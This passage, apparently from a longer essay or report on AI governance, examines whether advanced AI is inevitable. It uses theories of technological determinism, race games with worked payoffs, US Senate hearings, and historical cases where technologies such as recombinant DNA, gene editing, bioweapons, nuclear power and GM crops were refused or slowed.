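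Inventors also need other people's skills. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed ironworkers who could make a cylinder accurate enough to fit a piston, and even then they struggled. An industry capable of such accurate work takes a long time to develop, which helps explain why the steam-mill could not have come much earlier.

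Heilbroner admitted that this fell well short of proof. Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians can only count the inventions that somebody made, not the useful devices that nobody thought of or that people thought of and dropped. Two inventors who reach the same device at the same time also usually live in societies that reward the same things. Heilbroner's example is manufacturing with interchangeable parts, which the French and the English both tried early on but which took hold in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He thought that societies influence where people apply technology, even if its general level rises in a fixed order, and he recommended a "soft determinism" about its effects on social life.

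Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before those ideas had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could try the ideas, so somebody was bound to notice how useful they were. On this account, a breakthrough comes within a window of time that no single person can move very far.

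This explains well how the field began, but it fits the present frontier less well, because a doctoral student can't afford the experiments there. Computing also became cheaper partly because companies spent heavily to make it so. Dafoe mentions Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a trend so regular that it is hard to credit to anyone's decisions. But chipmakers and their suppliers used that forecast as a target when they planned their factories, and human decisions can produce a very regular trend when enough people aim for it.

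### The completion conjecture

Bostrom stated the long-run claim more precisely in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A basic capability is something like being able to fly, rather than a particular aeroplane. Governments can speed up or delay a capability by shifting research funding, but even if they neglect it, general progress will eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

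Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might be able to achieve it but never do, even though they continue other research. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example. The conjecture doesn't apply if research as a whole stops.

Bostrom compares predicting the future to predicting a journey, where it may be hard to say where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to say that she will have arrived after five. The conjecture is about the arrival and sets no date, so a government could ban superintelligence for three hundred years without refuting it. For someone deciding what to do about AI in 2026, that makes the conjecture much less useful than it first appears, since almost everyone now alive cares a good deal about those three hundred years. Bostrom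 also points out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe argues that competition can force a society to adopt a technology it dislikes, which neither Heilbroner's sequence nor the completion conjecture explains. He recalls an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to go through it, and replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group adopts something that makes it richer or stronger, its neighbours may have to adopt it too, or lose resources to that group. No one has to intend the overall result, and people who look only at individual decisions may never notice it.

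Dafoe's clearest case is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for about two centuries, until an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived in 1853 with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. The Japanese then learned Western industry as fast as they could. Dafoe also cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its ideas of local government, until around the Second World War. By then they had become too expensive, and the country moved to a national grid.

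Both examples support Dafoe's mechanism, but they also show how slow it can be. A refusal that lasts two centuries has not failed the people who lived during that time. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain today has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but he thinks politicians still respond strongly to any claim that their country is falling behind an adversary. AI companies and governments hear that claim constantly, so they are probably under more pressure than most people who adopt a technology.

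Competition also doesn't guarantee that the winners have chosen well. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental limits above military and economic ones, because a society can beat its rivals and still destroy what it depends on. Similarly, a country could win a race to build AI and then lose control of it, and selection would eliminate that mistake only after someone had made it.

### The tomato harvester and the bicycle

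In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised what he called naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops purely by its own internal logic and then moulds society to fit. He thought people who believed this overlooked the social and economic forces that shape technology. But he also rejected the opposite view, that only those forces matter and the machines themselves make no difference.

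One of his examples, which Leach retells, is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. It was expensive to buy and cheap to run, so it favoured large farms. An estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending taxes on something that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the critics as "antitechnology", although the farmworkers were objecting specifically to how the university had spent public money on one machine. People who object to the way AI is now being built can be dismissed as "antitechnology" too.

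Winner believed that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, before equipment, investment and habit make it hard to change. Economists call a similar idea path dependence. For AI, this would mean that some choices are still open but may not stay open for long.

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker went further in their 1984 paper *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, using the history of the bicycle. People in the 1870s did not agree on what the high-wheeler was, though today it may look like a clumsy first attempt at the modern bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists its makers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who hated cycling among the groups with a view. The athletic riders liked a fast machine that took some nerve to mount. Many women found it dangerous and impractical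 because they had to ride in long skirts. Pinch and Bijker use the term "interpretative flexibility" to mean that different groups see different problems in the same object, and so want different improvements.

The air-filled tyre is a good example. Its makers first offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre looked ridiculous, but then riders who used it began to win races. It now solved a different problem, speed, and the argument about it ended. Pinch and Bijker call this kind of settlement "closure". According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the modern design, with low equal wheels, a chain to the back wheel, a diamond frame and air tyres, took nineteen years to settle.

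The high-wheeler was not the inevitable form of the bicycle, although somebody in 1875 could have said that it was and that women would have to adapt to it. But the case is weaker evidence about whether some kind of human-powered vehicle was avoidable, since all the groups were arguing about designs for one. Racing, a form of competition, also helped settle the argument. *The Social Construction of Technology* notes that scholars in this tradition have written relatively little about structural influences, such as those political economists study. Dafoe makes a similar complaint. People who study individual inventors and users tend to find choices, while people who study centuries tend to find trends, and he thinks both can be right about the scale they study.

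### What exactly is inevitable

Much of the disagreement about whether advanced AI is inevitable goes away once people specify what they think is inevitable. They may mean that a capability will exist someday, that it will exist soon, that it will take its present form, or that society must use it in a given way. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others.

The argument from many builders is a fairly strong case that someone will eventually build superintelligence. If superintelligence is possible and research continues for centuries, preventing everyone from ever building it would take a remarkably durable effort. Such an effort is possible, but a prudent person would not count on it.

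Even if advanced AI cannot be avoided, it might be delayed, because few organisations can build the most advanced systems now and each depends on enormous spending. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically. Such acceleration might happen if AI began to speed up AI research, and Anthropic has since reported that its models do this. Advanced AI may well arrive soon if companies continue as they are, but this does not show that nobody could delay it.

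The argument supports even fewer conclusions about what form advanced AI will take. If somebody is bound to build very capable AI, it doesn't follow that the system must be a general-purpose model, that a company must own it, or that it must work without close human supervision. Competition may favour some of these features, as racing favoured the air tyre, but each needs separate evidence.

The word "inevitable" is most misleading when applied to how AI is used. A country may have to accept that AI can grade essays, but its schools can still ask teachers to do it. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits gives the example of American school districts that banned phones after smartphones had seemed a fact of life for years. Competition limits this freedom in some places more than others. A bank that refuses to use AI against fraud may lose money to criminals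 who use it, while courts have no competitors pressing them to let AI pass sentence.

Bengio (2024) chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the May 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its 75 contributing experts included nominees of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report's executive summary states that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and that the decisions of societies and governments will determine that future. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the eventual existence of some capabilities may be very hard to prevent. The report also states that a wide range of outcomes seemed possible, but an outcome can be uncertain without any government controlling it, as next month's weather is. The statement is much easier to defend when it concerns the speed, form and use of AI, because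 identifiable people make those decisions.

### The race as a game

A government or company may agree that the pace of AI is a choice but still think it has no choice itself, because its rival will race anyway. A simple game illustrates this reasoning. Each of two sides either races or holds back, and the numbers show how good each result is for one side.

| This side's choice | The other side holds back | The other side races |
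|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, each side gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for each side whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

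If we swap the 4 and the 3, joint restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. We write p for the chance that the other side holds back.

Value of holding back = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Holding back is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is more than 50%. Two sides that trust each other will both hold back, and two that don't will both race. In either case, neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. This is usually called an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is assured that the other will too.

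Which of these games the two sides are playing depends partly on how dangerous they believe a race to be. The payoffs in the table change if any race, by one side or both, has some chance of causing a catastrophe worth 0 to each side. At a 10% chance, racing alone is worth 90% of 4, or 3.6, which still beats the 3 from joint restraint. At a 40% chance, racing alone is worth only 2.4, a joint race 1.2, and holding back alone 0.6, so restraint pays if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back. The game changes from one to the other at a 25% chance of catastrophe.

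That 25% depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If it is worth −10 instead of 0, the change comes at about 7%. Two leaders could therefore agree on the chance that AI kills everyone and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks extinction is only slightly worse than losing. The assurance game also requires both leaders to think the danger is large. If a Chinese leader thinks it is small and an American leader thinks it is large, the Chinese leader races regardless, and the American leader expects this and races too.

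Verification makes each side more confident that the other is holding back, and it also makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose a side that races in secret gets a payoff of 4 if its rival doesn't notice, but only 2 if the rival notices and joins the race. With a 60% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 on average, less than the 3 from keeping to the agreement. The same is true for any chance of discovery over 50%. So even two sides that think AI is fairly safe, and would each love to win, can have reason to hold back if they can watch each other well and react in time.

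It is hard to tell from outside which game AI developers are in. Amodei and Altman's agreement in September 2026 that development should slow looked like a sign of an assurance game. But a company that intended to race would also want its rivals to slow down, and might say the same thing. Letting inspectors in would be better evidence, because a company that planned to cheat has more to lose from inspection than an honest one. Real races also involve more than two sides. If each of seven rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that they all do is only 48%. That is too low for restraint in the assurance game if one company racing is enough to make restraint fail.

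### Inevitability in the Senate

Legislators can change these payoffs, but only if they think it is worth trying. Leach looked for beliefs about AI that people from the industry often expressed and senators then took up. She studied recordings and transcripts of six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, covering 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped passages from their remarks and the senators' by theme.

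She found three: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. Senator Cory Booker used the same image of the genie as Dally. Altman contrasted giving people time to get used to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach points out that Altman left out the option of not building the system. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush.

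According to Leach, this made limits on development seem unfeasible and left senators to consider milder measures. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Senators who accept that AI is coming anyway will find this sensible, since they would have only its uses left to regulate. They will spend less time asking whether a company should need permission to train a more powerful system.

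Leach's quotations show that senators talked this way, but they can't show that it affected what the senators did, because she chose representative passages and did not compare these hearings with others in which nobody called AI inevitable. Blumenthal may have been making a realistic forecast about Congress. Senators also heard from supporters of a pause. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed the idea. Industry also dominated less than Leach suggests. She puts its share at ten of sixteen participants, but her own list has 21 names and counts Bengio, an academic, partly as industry.

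She also doubts that AI companies will ever deliver what they promise, which looks much weaker now that an AI model has proved the Riemann hypothesis. But whether or not the companies deliver, she finds it odd that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable and also as something that heavy regulation could hold back. They could consistently reply that AI is unstoppable worldwide while America's lead is fragile. But they would then be conceding that American law can affect what American companies build, and those companies are building many of the most advanced systems.

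### When the talk makes itself true

Eisikovits advises people to notice who calls AI inevitable, since companies that sell it have an obvious interest in the idea. That interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Dotson (2015) connects the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable with "permissionless innovation", the principle that inventors should be free to try things without asking first. If a technology is coming anyway, asking the public for permission seems pointless.

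Claims that the race is unstoppable can make themselves true in the assurance game, though not in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides race whatever they believe about each other. Suppose that in the assurance game each side thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.6, so both hold back and get 4. If a series of speeches about the unstoppable race lowers each side's confidence to 40%, the expected payoff of restraint falls to 2.2 and that of racing to 2.4. Both sides then race, as the speeches predicted, and each gets 2.

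Expecting advanced AI can help bring it about, even without a rival. Investors lend money for data centres because they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and developers then use those data centres to build the AI that the investors expected. A senator who thinks a limit on AI is hopeless doesn't draft one, and the next senator sees that nobody has drafted one and concludes that a limit is hopeless.

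But Dafoe fairly warns that people who hope to shape history may waste their effort if they are naive about what is possible, because competition may push back just as hard. In the game, a side that holds back because it wrongly believes its rival will do the same gets 1, the worst result. So telling people that AI is avoidable can also do harm if it persuades one country to stop alone.

One way to test a claim of inevitability is to ask whether it would still come true if nobody believed it. Published algorithms and the chips companies have already bought would still be available. But Anthropic's suppliers would hardly have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some running to 2045, for a technology they thought people might decide not to build.

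## Technologies that were refused, slowed or redirected

Valuable technologies do not always get built. History contains quite a few cases of capable people who had good reason to build one and kept declining. These cases differ in who decided, whether anyone asked the public, what people gave up, how they enforced the rule and how long it lasted, and for AI those differences matter more than the number of cases.

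### The pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could splice together DNA from different species to make recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a scientist at another laboratory, worried that the virus's genes might get into such bacteria and endanger laboratory workers, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg couldn't rule this out, so he put the work aside.

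In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Many scientists disliked the request, but Berg recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone complied. He could only have known this about open laboratories, since nobody was inspecting secret ones.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume work under strict rules, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year. These matched the precautions to the risk, from ordinary good laboratory practice at the lowest level, P1, to airlocks and exit showers at the highest, P4. Some experiments also required a strain of *E. coli* weakened so that only about one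 bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. Companies didn't depend on that money, but they generally followed the guidelines too.

Scientists paused some experiments for about seven months, then spent more time meeting the rules. The danger they feared hardly existed. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments in the following thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. Whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger is less clear. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would halve the harm if the organism caused stomach aches, but if it could destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

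The scientists did not ask the public, and some of them had wanted to avoid a public debate. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They also kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg defends this by saying that those uses were still far away and that three days were barely enough for the immediate risks. Engineered babies were indeed far away, but the Soviet government was already setting up a secret programme to use the new biology in weapons.

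Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts did get a say. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned from a newspaper in 1976 that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in his crowded city. The city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood organisers and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under tighter rules than the NIH's. The council agreed and banned P4 work altogether. (The National Library of Medicine's chronology is therefore mistaken that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law.)

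Biologists complained about the rules. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, protested that Cambridge had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed, and some Harvard researchers had to borrow space elsewhere. Yet when the biotechnology company Biogen chose a site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the city had already debated the research. A rival, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to question the scientists, the city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had such rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world. Harvard and MIT were surely the main attraction, so the rules can't explain much of the industry's growth there, but they clearly didn't drive it away.

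Cambridge had power over the research because it took place in buildings, and a city can refuse building permits. American communities tried something similar in 2026 when they voted on data centres.

### Cloned and gene-edited children

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and many governments soon banned the cloning of people. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but the United States still has no federal law that specifically prohibits it. No one has shown that a cloned child exists. The refusal has lasted, but countries gave up little by refusing. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, few people want a clone, and a country gains no advantage over its rivals by producing them.

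Heritable gene editing is more tempting, because parents might pay a great deal to spare their descendants a disease. It changes an embryo's DNA so that the child, and the child's children, carry the change. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had dealt with safety and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The organisers didn't explain how anyone would establish that consensus, and neither did the people who later demanded public buy-in for superintelligence.

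In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. China forbade this at the time, but only in guidelines, which *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes as less enforceable than laws. A court imprisoned He for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He is free and doing gene-editing research again, without government support.

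The ban survived this breach, and no laboratory is known to have repeated what He Jiankui did. The scientists and legislators who had made the rules mostly did not weaken them afterwards. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) summarises a survey which found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

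Companies are now testing how firm the ban is. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that have considered editing embryos for pregnancies. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that one of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, but its co-founder Cathy Tie was soon running another, Origin Genomics. Origin hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The journalist Katherine Long told the radio station KQED that a third company, Preventive, was looking at places outside the United States, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said the practice is legal.

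Much of the resistance to heritable genome editing comes from people who work with genes. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three gene-therapy organisations, one of which represents companies, for a ten-year moratorium. These organisations have a stake in the matter because a scandal over edited babies could damage the treatment of existing patients. Knoepfler's *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026) also calls for a temporary halt, because the science is improving quickly. When editing was crude, scientists could refuse it on safety grounds alone. If it becomes safe, they will need another reason to refuse it, and they have not yet asked the public what that reason should be.

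### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. It took effect in March 1975. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) count 188 countries as parties and only five that have neither signed nor ratified. The treaty has no verification system, partly because a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from an ordinary one.

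The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, and it broke the treaty from the beginning. Around 1973 it founded Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug maker. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people to work on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it existed.

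Nobody had asked the people of Sverdlovsk whether they would accept this risk, and they had no way to find out about it. Soviet weapons scientists seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Without inspectors, neither side could prove it wasn't cheating, and this kind of distrust ruins restraint in an assurance game.

Even so, the convention had some value. Most countries did not build biological weapons, and Imperiale and Casadevall know of no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with them. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with the weapons' own defects. Germs act slowly, drift with the wind and can infect the army that releases them, so an army with other weapons loses little by not using them. A government would find it harder to give up an AI system that wrote its software and planned its operations.

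### Three countries that voted

Austria built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, before consulting the public. With the plant finished and protests growing, the government held a binding referendum on 5 November 1978. Voters decided whether to bring into effect a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which parliament had passed that June and which would allow the plant to start. About 50.5% voted no, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes.

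Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents probably voted to oppose him rather than the reactor. He stayed, and won a larger majority the next year. Parliament prohibited nuclear power within weeks of the vote and put the ban into constitutional law in 1999. The finished plant has never run. Its owners built a coal-fired station nearby instead, and Austria has imported electricity from neighbours that use nuclear power. The refusal has lasted 48 years, longer than most reactors operate, even though the vote was so close that a small change in turnout might have reversed it.

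Sweden's referendum on nuclear power, held on 23 March 1980, was advisory. Voters chose among three "lines", all of which called for an eventual end to nuclear power. Lines 1 and 2 had the same main text, which allowed the country to finish and use twelve reactors and then phase them out as jobs and welfare permitted. Line 2 also had proposals for public ownership and energy saving printed on the back of its ballot paper. Line 3 would have stopped construction and closed the six working reactors within ten years. Line 1 got 18.9% of the vote, Line 2 got 39.1% and Line 3 got 38.7%. The remaining ballots were blank.

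Parliament took the 1980 referendum as a decision to close all the reactors by 2010. It also allowed the six unfinished ones to start, so Sweden doubled its number of reactors after a vote in which every option was a phase-out. In 2010, ten were still running, and parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors. In 2023 it removed the limit on their number. Sweden did not hold a second referendum. Swedes who wanted to keep nuclear power for good could not vote for that in 1980, and those who voted to end it had no direct say in the reversal. A defender of the reversal can reply that elected governments are entitled to change an old decision, especially an advisory one, and that many of the voters of 1980 had died by then.

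On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a citizens' initiative "for food from GM-free agriculture", against the advice of the government and parliament. It won 55.7% of the vote and a majority in every canton. For five years, farmers could not grow genetically modified crops or keep genetically modified animals, but research could continue, and shops could still sell imported GM food if they labelled it. In 1998, two-thirds of voters had rejected a more sweeping initiative, which would have banned genetically modified animals and all releases of modified organisms.

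The government paid for a research programme during the moratorium. In 2012 the programme's scientists reported no specific harm to health or the environment from GM crops, but only modest benefits for Swiss farmers. Parliament has nevertheless extended the five-year moratorium several times, most recently to 2030. Switzerland has given up little by keeping the ban, and a politician who ended it would annoy many voters to please a few farmers.

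The Swiss example is the most helpful of the three for anyone who wonders, as Sidley does, what voters could be asked about AI, because the Swiss voted to pause a particular use for a set period while allowing research to continue. It also suggests that the hard part may come when the pause runs out and nobody has agreed what evidence would justify ending it.

### When refusal is expensive

Many energy economists now think that rich countries' resistance to nuclear power was a costly mistake, and some governments have come to agree. Belgium, for example, repealed its law phasing out nuclear power in 2025. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, reports that safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at $1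 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives. People die because power companies burn coal instead, and its smoke damages hearts and lungs.

Restraint also stopped nuclear power from improving. Companies usually learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it. Suppose that each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of a plant by 20%. After three doublings, a plant costs 0.8³, or about 51%, of the original price. If public opposition stops construction after one doubling, the price stays at 80%, and opponents can correctly argue that nuclear power is too expensive. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened after about 1970.

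Regulators had little reason to correct the mistake. An official who approves a reactor that later leaks will lose her career, but nobody blames her for the people who die of coal smoke because she rejected one. The same group found this asymmetry in medicine. Testing covid vaccines in challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose, might have saved a month or more. The group's very rough estimates of the lives at stake run from many thousands to as many as a million.

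Another medical example is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, cites the ban alongside the 500,000 deaths these infections cause worldwide each year. The ban certainly set researchers back, but it can't be blamed for all the deaths over those thirty years, because there was still no approved vaccine nearly two decades after it ended.

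These cases complicate any demand that companies get the public's permission before going ahead, because holding a technology back also puts people at risk, usually without anyone asking them. If AI could cure diseases sooner, the patients who would die during a pause would be harmed by a decision they had no say in, as were the people who breathed the coal smoke.

### Profitable technologies that people left alone

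Katja Grace, who wrote the study of Asilomar and the essay on slowing AI, argues that people overestimate how strongly money drives technological progress. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs and the genetic engineering of people. She also points out that progress can stall even when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a medicine until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

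AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, counting only cases where someone expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on other people. So far the group has investigated nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering, which would cool the planet by, for example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Yet governments have not pursued it, and small campaign groups have stopped even modest experiments. Scientists also maintained something close to a taboo on the subject until the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006. Within two years, researchers were publishing more than twenty times as many papers on geoengineering.

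AI Impacts acknowledges its cases' main weakness, that the people who held back might not have been able to keep the gains. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company could charge for it. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. By contrast, AI companies charge their customers directly, and investors expect them to earn a great deal. Global spending on AI was about $100 billion a year when AI Impacts made its comparison. Anthropic alone has since committed about nine times that sum to its suppliers, spread over many years.

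The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). It includes radiological "death dust" that three countries abandoned, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller planned but no one built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Not everything on the list is persuasive. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol engines were manlier, but electric car batteries were also poor and remained so for most of a century.

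### Where advanced AI fits

The ratings below are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them up or down a step.

| Technology | Who could do it | Profit | Military value | Ease of detection | Public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Many laboratories, a small profession | Low then, high later | Uncertain | Hard, though scientists published their results | None before Asilomar; a residents' board in Cambridge |
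| Human cloning | Some specialised laboratories | Low | Almost none | Hard before a birth | Through legislators |
| Heritable gene editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Possibly high | Low | Hard before a birth | Mostly through legislators |
| Biological weapons | Dozens of states | None | Moderate, but unreliable | Very hard | Through legislators, in democracies |
| Nuclear power | Dozens of states and companies | Moderate | Some, through shared materials and skills | Easy | Referendums in Austria and Sweden |
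| GM crops | A few seed companies, then any farmer | High for the seed companies | None | Fairly easy | Referendum in Switzerland |
| Geoengineering | Any large state | Low for any one actor | Low | Easy at full scale | Campaign groups |
| Advanced AI | A few developers now, more later | Very high | High | Data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check | Little so far on whether to build it |

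Advanced AI is among the harder technologies to restrain when judged by profit and military value. The number of developers and, for now, the prospects for detection are more favourable to restraint, though detection may be harder than it is for nuclear power. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

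The cases also differ in how much harm a few violations can do. The risk from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that prevents nine plants out of ten prevents most of the harm. He Jiankui's breach of a worldwide ban affected three children. If a single superintelligent system could endanger everybody, a rule that stopped nine developers out of ten might achieve very little.

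These lists are hand-picked, because Grace, Maas and AI Impacts went looking for cases of restraint. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says still need proper analysis. Even if all of them were sound, we would need to know how many tempting technologies there have been to judge how common restraint is. The cases would be 16% of 1,000 such technologies, but less than 2% of 10,000. Nobody has counted them, and it may be impossible to do so because, as Maas points out, people remember the weapons that were built and forget those that were only proposed. The lists therefore can't give the odds of restraint for AI, but they do refute the claim that people always build what is valuable, because that takes only one good counterexample.

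Most of these refusals were delays. The pause before Asilomar lasted months, Sweden reversed its decision, and heritable editing may be only a few years from its first legal use. But a refusal that eventually ended, like Japan's of firearms, did not fail the people who lived while it lasted. The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. The biologists of 1975 used theirs to write safety rules, and within a few years they had learned enough to relax them. A pause in AI development without any safety research would mostly postpone the same danger.

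The hardest objection to answer is that none of these technologies offered both large profits and a large military advantage. Restraint did badly with the technologies that came close. From the 1780s to the 1840s England forbade the export of its new industrial machinery, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) recounts that people smuggled out machines, blueprints and skilled workers until parliament gave up and repealed the bans. The United States classified cryptography as a munition in 1954 and put it under the same export controls as tanks, according to *Restricting dangerous research*. The controls lasted while the customers were mostly armies and spies. Once banks and internet companies needed strong encryption in the 1990s, and anyone could copy the software, the government dropped most of them.

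However, England and the United States were trying to keep useful technology from their rivals, who naturally did all they could to get it. The Soviets saw a similar flaw in America's Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. None of these failures tested an agreement in which every side gave up the same dangerous technology and could check on the others. The biological weapons treaty required every side to give up the same weapons but did not provide those checks.

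Such checks would be easier for AI than for germs as long as AI depends on so many chips, but this may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smaller countries are rapidly acquiring AI chips, that companies are publishing ways to train one model across many scattered sites, and that AI may soon do much of the research itself. Nobody knows how far this can go before restraint becomes impossible, so a government that wanted to keep the option of refusing would have to start limiting the spread of chips and methods before it knew whether it would need to refuse.

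## Whether imposing AI's risks and changes requires people's consent

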